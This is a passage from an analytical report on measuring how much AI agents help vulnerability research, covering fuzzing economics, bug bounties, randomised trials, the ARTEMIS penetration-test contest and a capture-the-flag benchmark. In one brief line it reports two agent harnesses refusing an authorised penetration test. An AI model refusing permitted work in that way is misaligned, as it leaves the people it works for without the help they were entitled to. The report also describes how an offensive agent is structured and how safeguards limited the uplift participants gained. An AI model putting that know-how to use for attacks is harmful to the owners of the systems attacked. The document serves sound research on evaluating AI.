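Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time to study how the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends on the number of machines running it. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. Finding more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines, so each additional bug might require another doubling.

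Suppose, as a simplification, that one random input in 1,000 triggers the first bug, one in 2,000 the second, one in 4,000 the third, and so on. Each time the number of inputs doubles, testing finds roughly one more bug. Triggering a known set of bugs, by contrast, takes a fixed number of inputs, so twice as many machines can do it in half the time.

Böhme and Falk simulated the larger numbers of machines by compressing the times in the records of their fuzzing runs, as if each run had gone two or four times as fast. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly, so real costs would be higher. Their result also applies to a fuzzer whose method stays the same. A person or an AI model can learn from one bug where to look for the next, so neither necessarily follows exactly the same curve.

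Some evidence suggests that new findings drop off even faster when an AI searches the same code repeatedly. Tenable found that each pass produced half as many new issues as the one before, and it stopped after three passes. If a pass costs $600 and the first finds 40 issues, each issue costs $15. The third pass would find 10 more at $60 each, and by the sixth, each new issue would cost about $480. Tenable says three passes find almost seven-eighths of all the flaws if the first finds half, but that fraction applies only to the flaws that this harness and model can find.

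A logarithmic curve like the fuzzers' shows how far apart the equal-budget and equal-output ratios can be. Suppose that the number of bugs an unassisted team finds for a budget B is

V₀(B) = 10 × log₂(1 + B/$10,000).

For $70,000, the team finds 10 × log₂(8), or 30 bugs. To find 10 × log₂(64), or 60 bugs, it needs $630,000. If a team with AI finds 60 bugs for $70,000, it finds twice as many as the first team does on the same budget, at a ninth of what the first team would spend to find 60.

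The gap also depends on where the comparison takes place. Doubling the output means squaring the number inside the logarithm, and a little algebra then gives

equal-output ratio = 2 + B/$10,000

whenever AI doubles what a budget B can find. At $10,000 the saving is threefold, at $70,000 ninefold and at $150,000 seventeenfold. Someone who wants an impressive number can get one simply by choosing a large budget and reporting the saving. Organisers can prevent this by fixing the budget in advance and publishing each side's findings at several levels of spending.

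Average costs hide the same effect. The unassisted team's first 30 bugs cost about $2,300 each, but the next 30 cost $18,700 each. If AI has already found the first 30, hiring people to continue will look very expensive, and so will running more AI after people have finished. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that the market prices whatever remains scarce, such as a chain of iPhone exploits that can sell for $9 million. AISLE sells vulnerability discovery, but its argument fits these figures. The average price of AI findings can fall while the price of the remaining bugs rises.

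### What bounties cost, and who pays

Long before AI agents, software companies faced a similar choice between hiring staff to find vulnerabilities and paying outsiders to do it. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, or about $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox, or about $3,000 each.

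Network Computing's *Bug Bounty Programs Beat Internal Researchers* reports that, in the study by Finifter and colleagues, the Chrome programme cost $485 a day and the Firefox programme $658, while one member of a browser security team cost about $500. Google's most productive employee found 263 vulnerabilities in the period, compared with 371 bounties for Chrome. Mozilla's most productive employee found 48, compared with 148 bounties for Firefox. Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared well with hiring full-time researchers.

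Sridhar and Ng (2021) later found evidence in a large proprietary dataset that bounties are cost-effective, though Ng worked for the bounty company HackerOne.

These results are useful history but a poor baseline for AI, because the prices are more than a decade old and the easiest bugs of that time are gone. The company's accounts also leave out the unpaid work of bounty hunters, some of whom searched for weeks and found nothing. The typical recipient in either programme had earned only one reward, and only three of the 82 outsiders who reported Chrome bugs made more than $80,000 in three years.

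A bounty is therefore more like the $50 run than the $20,000 search, because the company pays only for a success and the people whose searches fail bear the cost of those failures. If ten people each search for 40 hours and one of them earns $3,000, the company has paid $3,000 for 400 hours of work that would cost $28,800 at $72 an hour. A company deciding whether to buy model usage or raise its bounties can fairly use the $3,000, plus the cost of handling reports, but a researcher comparing how efficiently agents and people search needs to count all 400 hours.

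*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery* (2023) found significant differences between the vulnerabilities that outside hunters report and those that internal teams find. Spending on one can therefore complement spending on the other, and a lower cost per finding is not enough to decide which a company should buy.

### When money cannot buy more experts

The calculations so far leave out the shortage of experts. DARPA says current methods of finding and patching vulnerabilities depend on a limited workforce, and a firm that wants 50 browser specialists next week will not find them at any normal day rate. It is much easier to add agents. Carlini and colleagues could do a thousand runs without a thousand people because they could run many copies of the same model in parallel.

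The scarcity of experts is a strong argument for AI, and a cost per finding based on today's day rates understates it. The first expert may cost $2,000 a day, but hiring the fiftieth means outbidding other employers or training someone for years. A fair comparison at equal output would include those higher costs.

Agents also produce many more reports, which experts still have to check. By May 2026, outside firms had checked fewer than a tenth of the candidates from Anthropic's open-source scan, and Help Net Security reports that the company blamed a shortage of people to do the work. Tenable likewise says that senior expertise, rather than the token bill, limits its programme.

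When experts are scarce, the useful measure is validated findings per expert-hour. Suppose a firm has one expert who works 1,600 hours a year and, without AI, finds one vulnerability every 40 hours, or 40 a year. If agents do the searching, the expert only checks reports, which takes four hours each. If half the reports are valid, each validated finding takes eight hours and the yearly total rises to 200. If a tenth are valid, each takes 40 hours and the total is still 40, regardless of token prices or how many agents the firm runs.

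## Trials that give AI to some people and withhold it from others

The cost of an AI search is fairly easy to record, but most comparisons have to assume what an unassisted team would have found for the same money. Organisers of a randomised trial measure this by recruiting people, randomly choosing who may use AI, and giving everyone the same task.

### Random assignment and crossover designs

Nobody can observe what one person would find in the same program both with AI and without it, because someone who has searched the code once already knows it. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not gives

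observed difference = uplift + difference that would have existed anyway.

Experts who like AI might find 12 vulnerabilities each, while those who avoid it find 8. If the AI users would have found 10 without it, the observed difference is 4 but the uplift is only 2. The other 2 come from differences between the groups that would exist without AI. Random assignment makes such differences zero on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as patience. In a small trial, chance can still put the stronger people in one group, so the result needs a confidence interval.

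In a crossover design, everyone works both with and without AI, on different programs. Half of the people use AI on program X but not on Y, and the other half do the reverse. Let x and y be the average scores on the two programs without AI, and U the uplift from AI. In the first group, the average score with AI minus the average score without it is U + x − y. In the second group, it is U + y − x. The average of the two differences is U, so it doesn't matter if one program is easier.

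A crossover usually needs far fewer people because each person's skill affects both of their scores and so cancels out. Its main weakness is carry-over. Someone who learns a useful technique from the AI on the first program may use it unaided on the second, which makes the uplift look smaller.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways a properly randomised trial can still fail. More people may drop out of one group than the other, the developer may update the model halfway through, or members of the control group may secretly use AI. Suppose AI raises the share of people who complete a task from 30% to 50%. If a quarter of the control group uses it anyway, 35% of that group will complete the task, and the measured gain will shrink from 20 percentage points to 15. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, monitoring compliance,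 and randomising whole teams where colleagues could share AI's answers.

### The RAND trial

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants were novices and people with technical training, and half could consult AI models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, which are sequences of linked steps toward a final goal. The challenges involved network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

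Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. These chains are therefore a poor measure of moderate uplift, because a tool can make someone much better at hacking without enabling them to finish a very hard task.

The gains on the easiest chain (18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants) are very uncertain. As a rough calculation, if half of the participants were novices, all the novices attempted this chain, and AI raised their completion rate from 30% to 48%, there would be about 39 novices in each group and the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. The 13-point difference between novices' and technical participants' gains is even less certain, with a margin of about 30 points either way if the groups were equally large. The trial is therefore compatible both with AI helping novices a great deal and with AI helping them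 no more than it helps technical participants.

Partial progress is a more informative measure here than completed attacks. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They suggest that AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If so, a trial that recorded only completed attacks would miss most of AI's benefit to them.

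Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the 78 participants with AI had a model refuse a query, and 40% of those, or about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards, and someone with an equally capable but unrestricted model might have gained more. To measure how much more, the organisers would need to randomly assign some participants to a model without safeguards. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't wouldn't show this, because those who asked for the most dangerous help probably met the most refusals.

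### Why timing only the finishers misleads

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both would be hard to interpret even in a much larger trial. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but AI can change who completes a challenge and is therefore included in the comparison.

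Two invented trials each have ten people per group and an eight-hour limit. In trial A, AI makes the two strongest people twice as fast and lets three others finish. In trial B, AI doesn't help the two strongest people and sends the next three after false leads, so they run out of time.

| | A, without AI | A, with AI | B, without AI | B, with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two strongest people | 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
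| Next three | Unfinished | 7 hours | 7 hours | Unfinished |
| Other five | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| Average for finishers | 4.0 hours | 5.0 hours | 5.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Average, counting unfinished as 8 hours | 7.2 hours | 6.5 hours | 6.7 hours | 7.0 hours |

If only the people who finished are counted, AI appears to slow people down in trial A, even though it helped five people and harmed nobody. In trial B, it appears to make people 1.8 times as fast, even though it helped nobody and harmed three. The last row shows the correct direction of the effect in both trials because it includes everyone.

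Counting an unfinished attempt as eight hours still understates the time needed, since the person might have needed twenty. Survival analysis treats the attempt only as taking more than eight hours. Medical researchers use these methods for patients who are still alive when a study ends. They can estimate how likely someone who is still working is to finish at each moment. A simpler alternative is to plot the share of each group that has finished by each hour.

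### How quickly the result aged

The follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues tested AI capabilities as of April 2026, about three months after the trial's last participants finished. In the trial, users asked chatbots for advice and then did the work themselves, for up to eight hours on the harder challenges. In the follow-up, Claude Code worked through the challenges, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

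RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the follow-up on 25 June. The trial alone suggested that AI gave non-experts little help with complete attacks, which was a fair summary of the chatbots of 2025 but already out of date when the trial appeared. An uplift estimate therefore needs to state which model was tested, how people used it, and when, because no single trial can support a claim as general as "AI gives novices little uplift".

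People without AI will probably do about as well on these challenges next year as they did in 2025, so their results remain useful, but the assisted group's results can go out of date within months. Organisers can reuse the old control group's results and recruit only a new assisted group, but then people are no longer randomly assigned to the two groups, and the new recruits may simply be more skilled. Randomly assigning a few of the new recruits to work without AI would show whether the old baseline still holds.

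Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had made on the same target in an earlier attempt. Organisers who reuse challenges need to reset every machine between attempts, or a later participant may get credit for someone else's work.

### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

Unlike the RAND trial, the reverse-engineering study by Basque and colleagues included experts. In this crossover trial, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two small compiled programs, with a language model available for one of them, chosen at random. The programs had 26 functions each and were of similar difficulty. Two researchers scored each participant's written explanation from 0 to 8, then divided the score by the minutes spent to get a rate of understanding.

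With AI, novices went from about 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a 98% improvement before rounding. Experts averaged about 0.08 over both programs, and their rate hardly changed with AI. The novices' gain has a p-value of 0.03, meaning a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time if AI had no effect. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.005 for new causal claims, so the result needs repeating.

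The trial could also have missed a moderate gain for experts. The group of 24 was small, and the statistical tests treated the scores with and without AI as if they came from different people, which loses much of the precision a crossover gains by testing each person both ways. The measure can also mislead, because it rewards stopping early. Someone who scores 3 points and stops after 30 minutes gets a higher rate (0.10 points per minute) than someone who solves the whole problem in 100 minutes (0.08).

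The detailed recordings suggest why experts gained so little. With AI, they spent much less time on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, but at least three times as long, on average, on two functions with custom logic. The time that AI saved on routine code went into the unfamiliar code, where vulnerabilities are more likely.

AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) after it appeared in the model's output. They spent more than twice as long as average on the functions involved. Participants who used the "find vulnerability" feature more tended to understand the programs less well. But nobody was randomly assigned to use it, and participants who were already confused may have been more likely to try it.

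In the study, 20 of the 96 written explanations contained misunderstandings, and half of those 20 came from people working without AI. The paper does not support the harsher summary from EURECOM, one of the institutions that ran the study, which says the model's suggestions sent participants after false leads in about 20% of sessions.

These results come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants also could not run the programs or use a debugger, so neither group had all its usual tools.

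### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports by far the largest gain in a security trial. Professional analysts sorted through emails that employees had reported as phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Analysts with Microsoft's agent identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it.

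Most of that gain comes from emails the analysts would no longer have to read. Of the 93 emails in the collection, 11 were malicious, and the agent classified all 93 correctly. Microsoft's product closes the reports that the agent considers harmless, so an analyst who uses it has less than an eighth as many emails to read. In the trial, analysts with the agent also read harmless emails. Bono then used their measured results to calculate the 6.5 figure, which is how productive they would have been on only the emails that the agent had marked as malicious.

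The ratio falls to 3.1 under less favourable assumptions, in which 20% of the emails are malicious, the agent catches only 80% of them, and 80% of its alarms are correct. Both ratios are per minute of an analyst's time and exclude the price of the agent, so they don't compare equal budgets.

The trial randomly divided 167 analysts into three groups: 52 worked without the agent, 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and 59 received their emails in the agent's order without being told that AI was involved. The third group is the best feature of the design because comparing it with the second separates the value of sorting the queue from the value of explaining each verdict. About 83% of the gain came from sorting the queue and removing the harmless emails, and 17% from the verdicts and explanations. A vulnerability study could use the same method to test whether AI helps experts more by choosing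 which files to read or by explaining what is wrong with them.

To see how analysts handle the agent's mistakes, Bono attached false verdicts with plausible justifications to some emails. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of the control group. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the analysts who saw the verdict were not significantly more likely than the control group to make the same mistake. Analysts thus seem to check "malicious" verdicts more carefully than "harmless" ones, which is worrying for software audits, where an agent may declare thousands of functions safe.

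Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the emails came from Microsoft's own employees. Random assignment keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but a company can still choose a task that suits its product or emphasise the most flattering of several ratios. Bono also publishes the less favourable ratios, and a twofold to threefold gain remains even when 30% of the emails are malicious. An independent trial on another company's emails would settle most of these doubts.

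Sorting emails is very different from finding vulnerabilities, but it resembles triaging vulnerability reports, which often takes more effort than the search. It is unclear whether the gain would carry over to triage, because analysts in this trial took about two minutes per email, while reproducing a reported bug can take hours, and an agent that closes a genuine report leaves a flaw unpatched.

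### Patching and writing secure code

*Helpful or Harmful?* describes a planned crossover trial in which 60 freelance developers will repair vulnerable programs with and without AI. So far, results are available only from a pilot with eight PhD students, who made 16 attempts with the small model GPT-4o mini and 16 without AI. They produced a secure repair in 8 of the attempts with AI and 7 of those without it.

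The pilot also shows that completion times can be hard to interpret. Attempts with AI took 13.8 minutes on average, compared with 15.6 without, but seven attempts with AI reached the 20-minute limit, compared with five without. The main trial will allow 30 minutes and use survival analysis to account for unfinished attempts. The researchers will also run hidden security tests on every repair to catch patches that pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. In the pilot, the only two such patches came from people working without AI. The researchers had expected the opposite, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion.

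One of the eight participants broke the rules by using a locally installed language model instead of the permitted one. The researchers have since tightened the instructions and disabled copy and paste during the unassisted tasks.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) compared developers who had no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Their code scored 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5 for security, respectively. The scores rose in the expected order, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), participants, mostly master's students, chose between pairs of patches that both fixed the vulnerability, so the study measured which good patches people prefer, not whether AI helps them reject bad ones.

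### What the developer trials warn about

Trials with ordinary software developers have exposed two hazards that a security trial will also face. The best-known trial comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI.

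The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and probably no longer applies. The misjudgement is still relevant, because nothing suggests that people have since become better at estimating how long they would have taken without AI. Tenable's claim of a fivefold gain for a senior researcher may be an estimate of this kind.

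The other hazard appeared when METR tried to update the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

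METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because a growing share of developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk being assigned "no AI".

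A trial can miss most of the uplift if developers keep a few tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI reduces seven of them to 9 hours each and the other three to 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. That is plausible, but it assumes developers know which tasks AI would speed up most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt this. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off too.

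Unfinished work was a problem here too, because some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI. One completed none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the longest ones, the remaining times without AI would be too short, and AI would look less useful than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. A security trial should record both elapsed time and the time a person actively spends, since an agent may greatly reduce active time without changing elapsed time.

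A security trial can avoid a problem in METR's trial with developers by assigning everyone the same program to search, so that participants cannot hold back the tasks on which they most want AI. People can still refuse to join, so the organisers should tell applicants about both conditions before assignment and report how many withdraw. If the keenest AI users all leave, the trial measures uplift only for those who remain.

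METR has since tried a design in which everyone works with AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

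This design would make recruiting much easier in security, but it measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one. Multiplying such ratios across several generations of models would give the total uplift only if somebody had compared people using the oldest model with people working without AI, on similar tasks.

### The trial that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned teams of professional vulnerability researchers to search live software with or without current agents. Each existing trial lacks several of these features. Aguirre and colleagues tested non-experts with chatbots on artificial targets. Basque and colleagues included experts, but used older models and small, specially written programs. Bono tested professionals with an agent, but the task did not involve searching for flaws in code. METR's developers worked on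 real software, but were not looking for vulnerabilities. All four trials measured individuals, so they don't establish whether AI helps as much in a team whose members already catch what the others miss.

The penetration test by Yu and colleagues comes closer in its task and its use of agents, but it doesn't show what AI adds for a team that spends weeks auditing the source code of a browser or an operating system.

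*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model, disclosed more vulnerabilities, with no detectable fall in quality or slowdown in fixing them. But Anthropic selected the firms, and large companies that were already expanding their security work may have been more likely to get access. Their disclosures might have risen faster than other firms' even without the model.

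A developer with limited places could remove that doubt with little extra effort. It could list suitable firms, choose by lottery which of them get the model first, and give it to the rest three months later. Until then, the waiting firms would form a proper control group of professional teams working on their own software. No firm would have to give up the tools it already uses, so the trial would measure what the new model adds to current practice, which for most security teams now includes some AI.

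## Direct contests and timed tasks between agents and people

Randomised trials with professional teams take months to organise, so most direct evidence on how agents compare with skilled people comes from contests in which both attack the same targets, and from tasks on which experts have been timed. This evidence can show what people find and what they cost, but it does not measure uplift directly.

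### Ten professionals, one university network and ARTEMIS

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes the most detailed contest. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI had ten professional penetration testers and several agents attack a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, all in normal use. Each professional received a flat $2,000 and had four days to do about ten hours of active work. People and agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine.

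Most of the agents ran in existing harnesses, but the researchers also built their own, called ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, one model acts as supervisor and keeps a list of tasks. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor starts a sub-agent with instructions written for that target. It sometimes runs several sub-agents at once. A triage module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 in every role and once with a mixture of models (Claude Sonnet 4 in the sub-agents, and five models taking turns as supervisor). Both runs lasted 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten.

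Each entrant's score is a sum over its valid findings:

score = Σ (TC + W).

W is the severity weight: 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. TC is technical complexity, which depends on the difficulty of detecting the flaw (D) and the difficulty of exploiting it (E), both on a scale from 1 to 10. TC is D + E if the entrant exploited the flaw and D − 0.2E if the entrant only verified it. For example, a flaw with D = 2 and E = 8 is worth 10 complexity points if exploited and 0.4 if only verified.

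| Entrant | Reports | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Professional P1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional P2 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Professional P4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Professional P7 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
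| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The table leaves out six professionals and one agent. Among the 15 entrants that submitted anything, the mixed version of ARTEMIS came second and the GPT-5 version seventh. The Claude Code and MAPTA harnesses refused the task, and the Incalmo harness stalled at the scanning stage.

GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, so the contest results depended heavily on the harness. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent did so in under two hours. A capture-the-flag benchmark would have missed the difference in scores between harnesses. On Cybench, a set of such challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance.

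The agents and the people also missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals took control of Windows machines through TinyPilot, a remote-control device with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS found the device but reported only two minor configuration faults. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old Dell management server, which none of the people managed to do. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load its page. The people gave up at that point, while ARTEMIS used a text command that ignores the error.

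The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, so it could carry out the attacks but had mainly failed to recognise where they were possible. An expert who knows where to look might therefore get much better results with ARTEMIS than it achieved alone, but the researchers did not test people and agents working together.

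### Other ways to score the same contest

The researchers published the rating of every finding, so it is possible to rank the entrants in other ways.

| Measure | First | ARTEMIS, mixed | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Published score | P1 | 2nd | 7th |
| Number of valid findings | P1 and P4 | 3rd | 7th (tied) |
| Severity only | P4 | 2nd | 7th (tied) |
| Complexity only | P1 | 3rd | 6th |
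| Published score, with full credit for verified flaws | P4 | 3rd | 6th |

Both versions of ARTEMIS rank about the same on every measure, while the professionals' ranks vary more. P4 found 13 valid flaws, as many as anyone, but the complexity score implies that P4 exploited only two or three of them. A client who wants a list of things to fix might well prefer P4's report to the winner's. P4's published severity score of 64 seems to be 8 points too low, the value of one critical flaw, since the individual ratings add up to 72. Correcting this would raise P4's total to 93.8, only 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS.

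The formula also has no penalty for false reports. The ten professionals submitted 71 reports, of which 69 were valid, one was a duplicate and one was wrong. The mixed version of ARTEMIS had two invalid reports out of 11, and the GPT-5 version had five. Deducting three points for each invalid report would put the mixed version below P2, and also below P4 if P4's score is corrected.

The researchers ran each configuration only once, which matters more than any of these changes. If the number of findings varies between runs as much as a count of random events does, nine findings are compatible with a long-run average from about 4 to 17. The mixed version could therefore be better than every professional in the contest or worse than most of them. The researchers acknowledge that the samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests.

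### What the contest implies about cost

The paper's abstract reports that ARTEMIS placed second and that certain variants cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the ranking and the $18 rate belong to different configurations. The one that placed second cost $59 an hour, while the $18 one placed seventh, with 55% of its reports valid.

The researchers based the $60 hourly rate on an average US salary of about $125,000 a year. The $2,000 fee comes to $200 an hour, which is closer to what a consultancy charges. The costs below for the ten scored hours assume that the agents' spending was steady.

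| | Cost | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| Ten professionals, at the salary rate | $6,000 | 69 | $87 |
| Ten professionals, at the fee paid | $20,000 | 69 | $290 |

Compared with assigning one employee for ten hours, the mixed version cost about the same and found 9 vulnerabilities to the average professional's 6.9, an equal-budget ratio of 1.3. The GPT-5 version found slightly fewer than the average professional for less than a third of the cost. Both versions compare much more favorably with a professional paid the consultancy-like fee.

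But these prices cover only the models. A researcher watched every agent session throughout, ready to stop it, while someone in the university's IT department monitored the network. The mixed version costs more per valid finding than a professional at the salary rate if the watcher earns more than $19 an hour, and the GPT-5 version does if the watcher earns more than $34. At $60 an hour, both versions would cost about $130 per finding. Constant supervision was a sensible precaution in a first experiment on a live network, but an organisation that came to trust the agent could drop most of it, so the agent's cost advantage at salary rates depends on how much supervision it needs.

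Counted as a team, the ten professionals found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, more than five times as many as the best agent run, with ten times the labour. Eight people found the TinyPilot flaw and six found a weakness in a newer Dell server. The remaining 55 valid reports covered the other 47 vulnerabilities, so at least 39 of those were each found by only one person. Because the findings overlapped so little, each extra person adds many new ones. Averaged over all possible pairs, two professionals would have found between 12 and 13 distinct vulnerabilities, and five would have found about 27.

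A pair of professionals would thus usually have beaten the best agent run, but a pair costs $1,200 at the salary rate, which would also buy two runs of the mixed version. The second run would need to find only about four new vulnerabilities to match the pair. For the price of all ten people, an organisation could buy ten runs of the mixed version or about 33 of the GPT-5 version. To reach 49 distinct findings, each run after the first would have to add an average of 4.4 new ones with the mixed version or 1.3 with the GPT-5 version. Whether the runs could add that many is unknown, because runs of the same agent probably overlap more than the pooling formula for independent searchers assumes.

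The contest therefore supports the narrow claim that one run of ARTEMIS could compete on cost with ten hours of one employee's time. Neither the contest nor the comparison of 49 against 9 shows whether ten agents could replace ten people.

Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, so a ten-hour limit favours whoever gets going fastest. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the scores are weak evidence of how well either side can avoid detection. P1, the winner, had done much reconnaissance before the official start. According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of the harness after studying how P2 had worked on the same network. If they used that version in the scored runs, ARTEMIS benefited from a competitor's experience. The printed instructions to participants don't forbid AI tools, so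 the people in the human baseline may have used them.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones would very likely do better. But the university fixed the reported flaws before the researchers published, so a newer agent can't take the same test unless someone rebuilds the old network.

### NeuroGrid and the choice of ratio

NeuroGrid, a much larger capture-the-flag contest with 36 challenges, took place online from 20 to 23 November 2025. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 AI-assisted ones. The assisted teams connected AI agents to the platform and people oversaw the agents, so the contest is closer to a test of uplift than the Stanford study was.

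The report's two main figures for the advantage in solve rate are 3.2-fold, for all teams that attempted anything, and 1.7-fold (27% of challenges compared with 16%), for teams that solved at least one. Among the assisted teams, 87 of 120 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of 958 human-only teams (46%). Counting teams that solved nothing as zeros gives average solve rates of about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7.

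The increase from 2.7 to 3.2 probably comes from how Hack The Box averages. It calculates the ratio of assisted to human-only solve rates for each challenge, then takes the mean of those ratios. For example, if assisted teams solve an easy challenge 50% of the time and human-only teams 40%, and the rates on a hard one are 3% and 0.5%, the ratios are 1.25 and 6. Their mean is about 3.6, although assisted teams solved only 1.3 times as many challenges overall. Hack The Box says the method stops the most popular challenges from dominating, but it also gives great weight to hard challenges that hardly anyone solved.

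How the assisted teams' advantage varied with difficulty depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. As a ratio, it was 2.4-fold on very easy challenges, peaked at 3.9-fold on medium ones and fell to about 3-fold on hard ones. In percentage points, it was largest on very easy challenges, where assisted teams solved 42.6% and human-only teams 19.1%, a gap of 23.5 points. On easy challenges the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a gap of 14.2 points. Three of the 36 challenges were not solved by any assisted team.

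The assisted teams' advantage also shrank among stronger teams, from 2.8-fold in the top quarter to 2.3-fold in the top tenth and 1.7-fold in the top twentieth. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best assisted team solved 32. These results fit the evidence from reverse engineering, where AI helped experts less than novices, but there were eight times as many human-only teams, so that side was more likely to include an exceptional one. If Hack The Box ranked each side separately, the top twentieth of the assisted side contained only six teams.

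Teams in NeuroGrid were not randomly assigned to use AI, although Hack The Box calls it a controlled comparison. A team that has already connected an agent to a contest platform is likely to be more committed than one that signed up out of curiosity, and more than half of the human-only teams that tried a challenge solved none. Leaving out teams with no solves removes some casual entrants, but also some of the teams that AI would have helped most. The true uplift could be well below the range of 1.7 to 3.2 if the assisted teams were more skilled to begin with, or well above it if some "human-only" teams used AI without disclosing it.

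The speed figures include only teams that solved each challenge. By median solve time, assisted teams were 1.4 times as fast overall and 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%. The report doesn't give team sizes or what the agents cost, so its ratios can't be converted into productivity. Hack The Box sells training for both people and AI agents, and the report recommends that security chiefs invest in training for staff who work with AI. The raw counts seem credible, but making 3.2 the first number on the cover was a marketing decision.

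### Time horizons

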